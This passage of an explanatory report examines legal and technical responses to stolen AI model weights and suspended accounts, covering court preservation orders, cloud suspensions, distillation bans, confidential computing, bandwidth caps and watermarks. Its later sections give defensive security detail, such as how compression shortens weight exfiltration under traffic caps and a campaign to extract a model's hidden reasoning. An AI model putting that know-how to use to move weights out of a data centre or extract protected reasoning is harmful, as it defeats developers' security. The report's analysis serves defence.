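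The next day, OpenAI (2025) protested in a letter that she was making it disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. It also argued that the deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions of conversations it still had.

In another *Order*, dated 16 May, Wang refused to change her mind and quoted her example from January. Someone who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete their chats. If such users delete more than others, the surviving chats will make the copying look rarer than it was.

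That is a sound reason to keep some deleted chats, but a weak reason to keep all of them. OpenAI could have saved a random sample for a few weeks, and an expert could have checked whether Times articles appeared in it more often than in ordinary logs. Wang invited the parties to suggest a test of this kind. An unsigned draft order from June provided for OpenAI to recover some of its storage costs if the matter ended in its favour.

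OpenAI won one exception on 27 May, when Wang clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order still covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and developers who used the API without an agreement that OpenAI would keep none of their data. OpenAI put the chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

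It also appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

The users were not parties to the case. Two tried to join it to object, and Wang denied both requests in June. One was a business that had filed without a lawyer, which companies cannot do in federal court. The other, Aidan Hunt, argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Wang replied that a private company keeping data for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. This left OpenAI to argue for its users' privacy, although it also had its own reasons to want the logs deleted. A court could instead appoint an independent lawyer to represent the users, which would be more practical than hearing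 from millions of them.

OpenAI's duty to keep preserving new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The parties had agreed to this, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved it on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI could go back to deleting new chats on its usual schedule. It said it would still hold some data from April to September, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The preserved period probably starts in April, before the order, because OpenAI keeps deleted chats for 30 days and so still had chats deleted that month when the order was issued.

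### Who may read the logs

The newspapers also wanted to examine conversations, which is a greater intrusion than having OpenAI store them. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute later narrowed to 20 million, and Wang ordered OpenAI to produce them. OpenAI appealed to Stein, lost, and complied.

OpenAI ran the conversations through a process meant to remove or mask names and other private information. The newspapers' side could examine them only under controls designed to stop it copying or printing irrelevant material. Both measures help, but masking is imperfect for chats because a user who describes a rare illness, a small town and a divorce may be recognisable without a name. The limits on copying therefore matter at least as much as the masking.

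Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. Demands can therefore grow after a small first sample.

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, thinks OpenAI is partly to blame. He says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. OpenAI does have to keep some data, because many users want their old chats. But his point applies to anyone who holds evidence, since keeping less leaves less for others to demand or steal.

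### A stolen model beside a hundred customers' files

Suppose a small company rents a cloud account to store files for a hundred businesses. An employee has hidden a stolen model there and is running it on a rented machine. The model and the machine's disks take up 3 terabytes, and the customers' files take up 60. Police obtain a warrant, and the model's developer wants everything frozen.

The cloud provider should first disconnect the machine and block access to the model's folder. A neutral forensic firm then saves the machine's memory, takes verified copies of the disks, the model and the access logs, and returns the rented machine to the provider. If the machine costs $20 an hour, keeping it reserved for a month would cost $14,400, while storing the 3 terabytes at $25 per terabyte would cost $75 a month. Once the copies pass their checks, the provider can remove the model from the account,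 because the sealed copy preserves the evidence.

It is harder to decide whether to copy the customers' files too. Doing so would raise the monthly storage bill to only $1,575, but privacy is a strong reason to leave them out, because the firm would be holding the records of a hundred businesses that nobody suspects. However, the employee may have hidden a second copy of the model among their files. The firm could list file sizes and hashes, and hold back only known copies of the model and unexplained files large enough to contain a substantial part of it. The customers could have everything else back within a day or two. A model split into thousands of small pieces could escape this check, so the firm should also look for large groups of files that appeared at about the same time.

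The forensic firm acting as custodian should answer to the court, as with Li's devices, especially since it will be searching other companies' files. A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), after agents with a warrant for ten baseball players' drug test results took many more. In a separate opinion, Chief Judge Alex Kozinski advised that specialised staff or an independent third party should separate the relevant data before investigators see them. A custodian of model weights also needs to keep them encrypted and offline.

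The police should pay to store the data they need as evidence, and the developer should pay to store anything extra it asks for. A judge can later make the employee reimburse them. Paying as it goes gives the developer a reason to ask for less. In the Megaupload case, the parties could demand that Carpathia keep everything without paying for it themselves. The provider should not have to pay for storage after the first few days, and the customers should not have to pay to get their own files back.

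The firm's examiners can check sizes and hashes without opening a customer's documents. If they find a suspicious file, they should ask its owner about it before opening it, unless the owner is a suspect. If a customer may have legitimately stored a large model of its own, the examiners can compare its weights with the stolen ones and tell the developer only whether they match. The police can read what the warrant covers, and the suspect's lawyers need supervised access to the same evidence. Megaupload's lawyers had to ask the judge for such access, which seems an unnecessary obstacle.

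The judge could review the hold after 14 days and then every 30 days. At each review, a customer's file would go back automatically unless someone explained why it should be held longer. The sealed copy of the model should stay locked until the judge decides otherwise, since releasing it by mistake could be irreversible. The provider should tell every customer the review dates and whom to contact. Some customers may have closed or may not get the message, so the files of those who don't reply should stay in the account for a fixed period, say six months, with a final warning before the provider deletes anything.

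## Nayara, Amsterdam Trade Bank and ChatGPT: contesting a suspended account

Megaupload's customers lost their files because of a case against someone else. A provider can also cut off a customer for reasons specific to that customer, usually without going to court, and the customer must then find someone who can reverse the decision. Microsoft cut off a Dutch bank in 2022 and an Indian oil refiner in 2025 because of sanctions connected with their Russian owners. In a California case from April 2026, a woman asked a judge to keep the ChatGPT account of a man who had allegedly stalked her locked after OpenAI had suspended it. None of these disputes involved stolen weights, but a company locked out of its own models would need the same remedies.

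### Nayara Energy sues in Delhi

Nayara Energy runs more than 6,750 petrol stations and a refinery in Gujarat that can process 20 million tonnes a year, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within ten days Microsoft had suspended the company's email, Teams messaging and cloud tools.

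Nayara called the suspension a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Its argument was reasonable, because EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and business done there, but Nayara was an Indian company suing Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. Nayara also argued that its licences were valid and that Microsoft should have warned it first.

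The main harm Nayara claimed was losing access to its own data. It switched to the Indian email provider Rediff but could not recover the messages and files stored with Microsoft, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* (2025). The refinery also cut production that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions therefore probably did far more damage than the loss of email. Microsoft did not publicly explain what it stood to lose by continuing the service, though it presumably feared penalties in Europe.

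Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect one side until arbitrators can hear the dispute. On Monday 28 July the judge issued notice to Microsoft, formally calling on it to respond. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025), and Nayara withdrew its petition.

Nayara said the court had disposed of the case in its favour. But LawChakra's *Nayara Energy Withdraws Case Against Microsoft After Sudden Suspension Sparks Legal Showdown* reports that the judge made no interim order, and the judge's words, quoted by Yadav (2025) in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services*, are neutral. The judge saw no reason to keep the matter pending once the services were back, and left Nayara free to return if it had the same trouble again. Microsoft was also discussing the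 matter with the European Union, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. The lawsuit probably sped up the restoration, but no court decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services.

### A bankrupt bank's mailboxes

Amsterdam Trade Bank had about 23,000 private account holders and belonged mostly to Russia's Alfa Bank. The United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April 2022, with a 30-day transition period. Microsoft shut down the Dutch bank's systems about eight days later. The bank's court-appointed bankruptcy trustees complained that Microsoft could have waited a month, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication. Amazon, another supplier, gave notice of a similar move, according to GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*.

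The bank applied for its own bankruptcy on 22 April. The Dutch central bank's letter to the finance minister, DNB's *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), describes problems that went beyond Microsoft. Other Dutch banks were refusing to carry out its payments, employees were leaving, and American software suppliers planned to end their licences on 6 May.

The trustees needed the bank's emails and contracts to work out what it owned and why it had failed. Microsoft refused them access. It said nobody could force it to risk criminal and financial penalties, and that the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exemption. It also regarded a foundation the trustees had set up to wind down the bank as an obvious attempt to get around the sanctions.

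The trustees used a *kort geding*, a fast Dutch procedure for provisional orders, and the law strongly supported them. Under article 105b of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, a business that holds a bankrupt company's records must give the trustees access to them in readable form. This includes records in the cloud, and the business cannot withhold them because of an unpaid bill, as VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* (2022) explains.

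On 3 May, 11 days after the bankruptcy, the judge gave Microsoft 48 hours to provide full access and barred it from deleting anything. Each day of delay or each deletion would cost it €10 million, up to €100 million. He thought that an exemption would take months and that Microsoft had not shown that cooperating carried any significant risk. He also criticised the company for not making clear which of its subsidiaries the trustees should sue. Two days later, a trustee told reporters that the two sides were "almost there" and that he expected no fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022).

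Wessels (2023), in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*, thinks the judge gave too much weight to the account holders, because the Dutch deposit guarantee would pay them anyway. That is partly fair, since the guarantee covered up to €100,000 per person and paid out within ten working days. But other creditors weren't covered, and the trustees could hardly investigate the bank's failure without its records. The trustees were also asking only to read old data, not to restart the bank, so giving them access did little to weaken the sanctions.

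VBK suggests that Microsoft may have waited for a ruling so that it could justify itself to the authorities later. If so, a quick court order helped both sides.

### A ChatGPT account locked until a hearing

Details of the California dispute come largely from the woman's lawyers, Edelson PC, in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). They say OpenAI's safety systems flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in late August 2025, and that OpenAI deactivated it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld its decision after what it called a careful review. The next day it reversed itself and apologised for the inconvenience.

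In November the woman reported him to OpenAI for using ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she did not see it take any action. In January 2026 police arrested him on charges that included making a bomb threat. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, then ordered his release on 8 April because of a delay in moving him from jail to a mental health facility.

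OpenAI says it suspended the account that day, while Edelson PC says OpenAI promised on 9 April, the day the woman sued, to suspend it. Judge Harold Kahn heard her application on 13 April. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

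California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A strong showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other. The woman described threatening voicemails and a coded death threat. Her lawyers argued that OpenAI would suffer no harm because it could suspend an account "with the click of a button".

This comparison leaves out the man who used the account. *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that he was not a party to the case and that the judge did not hear from him. OpenAI did raise his right to free speech, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The post agrees that the order raises serious constitutional concerns, which OpenAI's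 own decision to suspend him would not.

His absence also affected the evidence. The woman's lawyers cited a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans. The Volokh Conspiracy guesses that the chat was about his theories on sleep apnoea in pregnancy. He or a lawyer appointed for him could have explained the title.

Given the threats, a lock of about three weeks seems justified. Ordering the chat logs to be handed over without hearing from the user is harder to defend, because disclosure, unlike a lock, cannot be reversed. Judge Kahn could have first ordered disclosure of just the passages about the woman and anyone else the user might have threatened. No ruling from the 6 May hearing seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the lock became a longer injunction.

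### What a customer can rely on

A customer's first recourse is usually the service contract, which the provider wrote. Google Cloud's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to fix a usage policy violation, but let Google suspend service immediately for reasons such as a security threat or a legal duty. Amazon's cloud agreement lets it suspend an account as soon as it gives notice, and the customer still owes fees during the suspension. Contracts like these often cap the damages a customer can claim, so a customer who wins a lawsuit a year later may not recover the cost of a month without service.

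**Interim relief.** A court can order a provider to restore access before deciding the whole dispute, but the customer still needs a legal claim. Nayara relied on its contract, and Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees relied on bankruptcy law. Both had lawyers and could show urgent harm to a large business. A student who loses a $20 subscription is unlikely to go to court, even with a stronger legal claim.

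The **Digital Services Act (DSA)** is an EU law covering online services offered to people and businesses in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It gives some customers a cheaper way to object.

- Article 17 requires a hosting provider to give a statement of reasons when it suspends an account because the customer's content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must give the facts, the legal or contractual ground, whether the provider used automated tools to decide, and how to object.
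- Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the provider for free. Software alone may not decide the complaint.
- Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. Its decision does not bind either side.

Article 17 covers all hosting services, including cloud storage. Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public, and they exempt most small businesses.

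| Service suspended over the customer's content | Statement of reasons | Internal complaint and outside dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Public model or code repository | Yes | Yes |
| Private cloud storage or rented server | Yes | Usually not |
| ChatGPT account or API key | Unsettled | Probably not |

The last row is uncertain because the EU adopted the DSA a month before ChatGPT came out, and the law's definitions do not fit chatbots well. A chatbot provider stores its users' conversations, which looks like hosting, but it does not normally show them to the public.

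A customer outside the EU often has only the contract to rely on. The same is true of an EU customer whose provider suspends the account for a reason unrelated to content, such as an unpaid bill, a suspected stolen key or sanctions. The DSA would not have helped Nayara even if its offices had been in the EU. The DSA also doesn't require the provider to restore the account while a complaint is pending, whereas the American counter-notice procedure for copyright claims sets a deadline for restoring the material.

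### Bans for distillation

Providers also suspend accounts in bulk, most visibly to stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a rival model on their models' outputs. OpenAI, for example, bans whole networks of linked accounts at once. Its service agreement generally prohibits customers from distilling its models, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the company said on 20 November 2026 that it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

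One campaign shows why OpenAI looks for networks. On 24 and 25 July 2026, it saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests, about four each, to try to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It then found related activity among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, but did not know whether everyone involved was working together. Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.

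Anthropic reports similar numbers. In February it disclosed campaigns by three Chinese laboratories involving about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It has since banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). Some of those customers may not have known they were using Claude.

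Four odd requests from one account prove very little, so a provider has to rely on what accounts have in common, such as a payment card, an internet address or the wording of their prompts. Innocent people can share these too. A university may send all its students' traffic through a few addresses, and a reseller may pay for a distillation network's accounts with the same card it uses for ordinary customers who wanted a discount.

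On 8 November, people on Chinese social media complained that OpenAI had banned accounts en masse, in some cases without an email explaining why. OpenAI had not commented by that evening, and nobody has confirmed how many bans were mistakes. Many complaints came from people who had resold or shared access, but some said they had used their accounts only for themselves. OpenAI usually takes appeals through a link in the suspension email, so people who never got the email could not appeal that way. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then restored the account with an apology after 11 days.

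Neither company seems to have published how many distillation bans were wrong or how many people appealed them. Anthropic's transparency reports give totals for banned accounts and appeals, but these cover every kind of violation.

### How many bans could be wrong

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a provider checks 10 million accounts in a week, and 20,000 of them are being used to distil its models. Its software catches 95 per cent of those, or 19,000 accounts, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 9,980,000, or 9,980 accounts. If the provider bans all 28,980 flagged accounts, 34 per cent of the banned accounts are innocent. The share is this high despite the low error rate because innocent accounts far outnumber the distilling ones.

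Appeals would reveal only some of the mistaken bans. If half of the innocent customers appeal and reviewers restore 90 per cent of those accounts, the provider reverses 4,491 bans, or about 15 per cent of the total. That figure would understate the error rate by more than half, because 5,489 innocent customers would still be locked out.

If better software wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of innocent accounts, only about 5 per cent of the bans would be wrong. The provider could also have people check each account before or soon after a ban. Checking 28,980 accounts at five minutes each would take 2,415 hours, or about a week's full-time work for 60 people, which a leading AI company can afford.

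A provider can also make its model harder to copy, which reduces the need for bans. In OpenAI's own tests, one attack to recover the model's hidden reasoning worked 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards. These safeguards do not prevent training on the model's ordinary answers, so OpenAI will still need some bans.

### Whether to warn the customer first

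Warning Nayara or Amsterdam Trade Bank would have carried little risk, because Microsoft did not accuse either of misusing its services. The American sanctions also came with a transition period. A week's notice would have let both companies save their email and find another provider. A provider suspending an account over sanctions, an unpaid bill or a licence dispute should normally give notice first, unless the law requires it to act immediately.

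Notice is much more dangerous if the provider thinks an account contains stolen weights. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a thief could copy a 130-gigabyte model, the size of the largest one in the 2023 LLaMA leak, in about 17 minutes, so even an hour's warning would be too long. The thief could also delete access logs and files, although the provider can prevent that loss by copying them before giving notice.

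In such a case the provider should first save the evidence and block the suspect files, then tell the customer at once. Article 17 of the DSA follows roughly this timing, requiring a statement of reasons no later than the start of the restriction. If police have asked the provider to keep quiet, it may have to delay its explanation, but the delay should have an end date.

A distillation network can collect a lot of data in a day, so a provider can reasonably block it without warning. The provider could start with a 48-hour suspension and make it permanent only after someone has checked the account. Even a short suspension would hurt a business whose product depends on the API, so the provider should check accounts with a long payment history first, ideally within hours.

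Whoever reviews an appeal should not have made the original decision, and should see all the evidence behind it. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI reached opposite conclusions about the same account on consecutive days. Before a reviewer restores an account flagged for threats of violence, a second person should have to agree.

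## Encrypted weights and revocable keys: containment built in before a theft

A developer can revoke access to stolen weights, as a provider revokes an API key, only if it built in that ability before the theft. The most promising way to do this is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted and releases the decryption key only to hardware that can prove what software it is running.

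### From storage to revocation

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by a security firm and an AI developer, describes such a system. The developer encrypts the finished weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key that stays in a key server. Both the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because neither is usable without the key server.

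The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the operating system cannot read. When the environment starts, a security chip hashes the software that loads, and the hardware signs the results to produce a statement called an attestation. A program altered to copy the weights would have a different hash.

The environment sends the key server the attestation and a newly generated temporary public key. The server checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If they match, the server decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back, so that only this environment can decrypt the data key. If they don't match, the server releases nothing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes a version in which the model's owner keeps the main keys in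 hardware security modules, which are devices built to protect keys.

Inside the environment, the software decrypts the weights and runs the model. It has to decrypt them completely because computing on encrypted data is still too slow for large models. Most of the calculation happens on separate AI chips. Some of these, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected environment, but with others the weights travel from the main processor unencrypted. An attestation proves only that the approved software is running, so if that software has a flaw that leaks the weights, it will still pass the check.

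To revoke access, the developer removes a machine or a software version from the approved list, or disables the key. The key server then refuses the next request. NVIDIA notes that the attestation check is typically a one-time event at start-up, so a model that is already loaded keeps running, and someone has to shut that machine down separately. The developer could instead write the software to request permission again every hour and erase the weights from memory if the server refuses. A forgotten machine would then run for at most an hour, but a long outage at the key server would also stop every legitimate copy.

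Developers have to revoke access for retired software too. If they withdraw a version because of a security flaw but leave it on the approved list, an intruder could start the old version and exploit the flaw.

### Which thefts revocation contains

| What the thief has | Effect of revoking access |
|---|---|
| The encrypted file | The file stays unreadable |
| Control of an approved machine that loads the model | The machine cannot load the model again, but a running session continues until someone stops it |
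| The encrypted file and a copy of the data key | None |
| The decrypted weights | None |

A thief who has only the encrypted file can still store it and wait for a break-in at the key server or an advance in codebreaking. The developer can remove the risk from the key server by encrypting its own copy with a new key and destroying every copy of the old key. But that effectively deletes the stolen copy permanently, and investigators might later want to open it to prove what it contains. A custodian could instead hold the old key offline until the case ends.

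Unencrypted copies are the bigger problem. Training normally takes place outside the protected environment, so unencrypted weights exist before the system receives them, and a forgotten backup would defeat the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copy after encryption, or training the model inside a protected environment.

Anyone who can edit the key server's approved list can, in effect, decrypt the weights. If the key server belongs to the same cloud account as the weights, an intruder with an administrator's password may control both. Running the key server elsewhere avoids this, but the developer then has to build and secure it. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the server offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights. It also recommends logging every decryption. After a theft, that log may show which machine received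 the key and when.

### What laboratories say about their own use

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted program the company was building to decrypt the weights and pass them to the AI chips, while keeping the unencrypted weights from most of the surrounding software. Anthropic said it was "still early in this work". Because the technology for sharing encrypted memory with those chips was immature, it still relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates one virtual machine from another.

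A month earlier, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) had listed controls already in place. An employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic had also introduced "preliminary" limits on outbound traffic. It designed these protections against criminals and ordinary insiders, and left sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope.

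Cohere, another developer, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted that uses attestation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the service runs in a protected virtual machine and that a separate Intel service checks the attestation. The goal stated in Cohere's *Security Model* is to stop the cloud operator, the model provider and Cohere itself from reading customers' prompts and answers. Disabling stolen weights is a different goal, although much of the technology is the same.

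OpenAI began replacing encryption keys when it locked up its experimental model in July 2026, so it evidently encrypts at least some stored weights. But encryption in storage does not by itself control which software can decrypt the weights. No leading laboratory seems to have announced that it runs its flagship model entirely under the design described here.

### Buying time by limiting outbound traffic

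Revoking keys no longer helps once an intruder reaches decrypted weights, but the intruder still has to get them out of the data centre. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation, as they could with an algorithm. A cap on outbound traffic slows the transfer, which gives responders a chance to cut it off. An incomplete copy of the weights usually falls far short of a working model.

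A model with 1 trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours (80,000 seconds).

A thief may be able to shrink the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of ability. Those figures are for weights stored at two bytes each. The example already uses one byte per weight, so it could shrink by 8 to 50 times.

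The table also includes a much tighter cap of 2.8 megabits a second, which is the average traffic of a text-only service if, as Brown and colleagues assume, a million people each receive ten pages a day.

| Copy | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 2.8 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 33 days |
| 8 times smaller | 125 gigabytes | 2 hours 47 minutes | 4 days |
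| 50 times smaller | 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes | 16 hours |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole allowance. In July 2026 OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to stop the tests after an alert. At 100 megabits a second, a thief would have sent a quarter of the uncompressed model by then, or all of either compressed copy. The tighter cap would have left enough time in all three cases. If nobody had noticed for three weeks, as with METR's stolen key, it would have left enough time only if the thief was sending the uncompressed file.

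The evidence is stronger for the lower end of the compression range than for the upper end. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 14, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percentage points. A model of 7 billion weights lost about 9 points when compressed by a factor of 7, though under less favourable test conditions. For a model of 70 billion weights, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full evaluations. They think larger models may compress better, so a developer should at least plan for a file one-eighth of the original size.

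The estimate of a thief's chances also depends on a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, which is assumed rather than measured. In the text-only scenario, where the thief has to hide the data in ordinary traffic, sending a model of 1.8 trillion weights takes about 6,000 days, or 190 days after 32-fold compression. Compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent, a thief sending compressed weights would succeed only 15 per cent of the time. The calculation also leaves out the processing needed to compress the weights on the victim's machines, which a defender might notice.

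Low bandwidth caps are practical for text but much less practical for images and sound. If each of the million users also received one image a day, average traffic would rise to about 142 megabits a second. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the image and sound generators. The cap also has to apply to the facility's combined outbound traffic, because ten servers sending 100 megabits a second each could transmit the uncompressed model in a little over two hours. A cap does not prevent someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

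Anthropic expects its limits on outbound data to eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected. It says introducing the limits has already forced it to learn how data leave its systems. That knowledge is useful in itself because an alarm for unusual traffic works only if the company knows what normal traffic looks like.

### Marks that identify a copy

Brown and colleagues tested three defences in the weights themselves. The first was extra training to make the weights harder to compress, which made the compressed file only 3 to 10 per cent larger. In the example above, that would add at most 17 minutes to a transfer of nearly three hours.

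The second defence changes the weights at intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found that a knowledgeable thief could easily undo this for a single layer. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still delay a thief somewhat.

The third, a forensic watermark, worked best. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights to encode a 128-bit message giving the time and the server the copy came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip, so giving every server its own marked copy would take little computing time. After the researchers trained the model a little further, fewer than 3 per cent of the mark's bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message.

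The researchers tested only one layer and did not try to remove the mark. Heavy compression also changes the weights, so before relying on the mark, a developer should check whether it survives compression.

A mark identifies a copy but cannot disable it. If stolen weights appear online, investigators can use the mark to work out which server to isolate and which logs to save, and to support an application for a court order. The mark does not identify the thief, since several people may have had access to that server.

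### From RAND's levels to data centre standards

Much of this work uses the five security levels that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes Level 1 as a defence against amateurs and Level 3 as one against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and Level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

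RAND's Level 4 includes confidential computing "when available" and hardware-enforced limits on output. At Level 5, weights not in production use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. In mid-2024 RAND judged Level 5 impossible to achieve and confidential computing not yet ready for production. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but they disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought these would be very useful and place little burden on customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate use. The difference between text and images may explain part of that disagreement.

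Several groups have since tried to turn the levels into working standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a Level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for buildings that would meet Level 5 while running models for users. The design uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction.

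In the agenda for its July 2026 workshop, the US standards agency NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for Level 3 and on a framework for data centre security. The law firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a draft NIST publication that analyses threats to AI data centres and recommends basic protections. These are mostly drafts and designs, and they do not show that any laboratory has reached Level 5.

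### Who should hold the power to disable a model

A developer that can disable a model can also misuse that power, and so can anyone who breaks into its key server. An intruder could cut off every customer at once and demand a ransom. Revocable keys add little to this danger when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can already switch it off. They add much more when customers run encrypted weights on their own machines. A developer could then stop a hospital's model over a disputed invoice, and the hospital might have no more warning than Nayara had when Microsoft suspended its email. Revoking the keys also wouldn't stop a thief who already had decrypted weights.

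Dividing control reduces the risk. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties check the trusted software and run independent key servers. One way is to split the key among five organisations so that any three parts can rebuild it. Each organisation checks the attestation itself and sends its part directly to the protected environment, so none holds the whole key.

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into each organisation in a given year. If one organisation holds the whole key, the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting it. If five organisations each hold one part and the attacker needs three parts, the chance falls to about 0.12 per cent. This assumes the break-ins are independent, which would be wrong if all five used the same flawed software. Five companies in one country might also have to obey the same government order. Splitting the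 key also protects against accidents, since the model remains usable if two parts are lost.

The drawback of this arrangement is that three organisations have to withhold their parts before the key becomes unavailable, which may take too long in the first hour of a theft. A reasonable compromise would let any one of them suspend key releases for 24 hours and require three to extend the suspension. An attacker would have about a 23 per cent chance each year of breaking into at least one organisation and triggering a false stop, but each stop would end after a day unless two others agreed to continue it. If the software checks for permission only at start-up, a stop would not interrupt models that are already running.

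Customers who run the model themselves also need terms that specify when the developer may revoke their access, what notice and reasons it must give, and who hears an appeal. Revocation doesn't end on its own, so the approved list should record when each emergency entry expires. Governments could require similar controls in chips, and then who holds the keys would affect far more people than one developer's customers.

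## What governments can order: incident reports, cloud accounts and chips

A developer whose unencrypted weights have been stolen has no key to revoke and may ask the government for help. Several recent laws mention stolen weights, but they mostly require the developer to report the theft and do not give the agency that receives the report the power to stop the thief. Governments have more power over the computing hardware a thief needs, mainly under older laws on sanctions and exports.

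### Which thefts developers have to report

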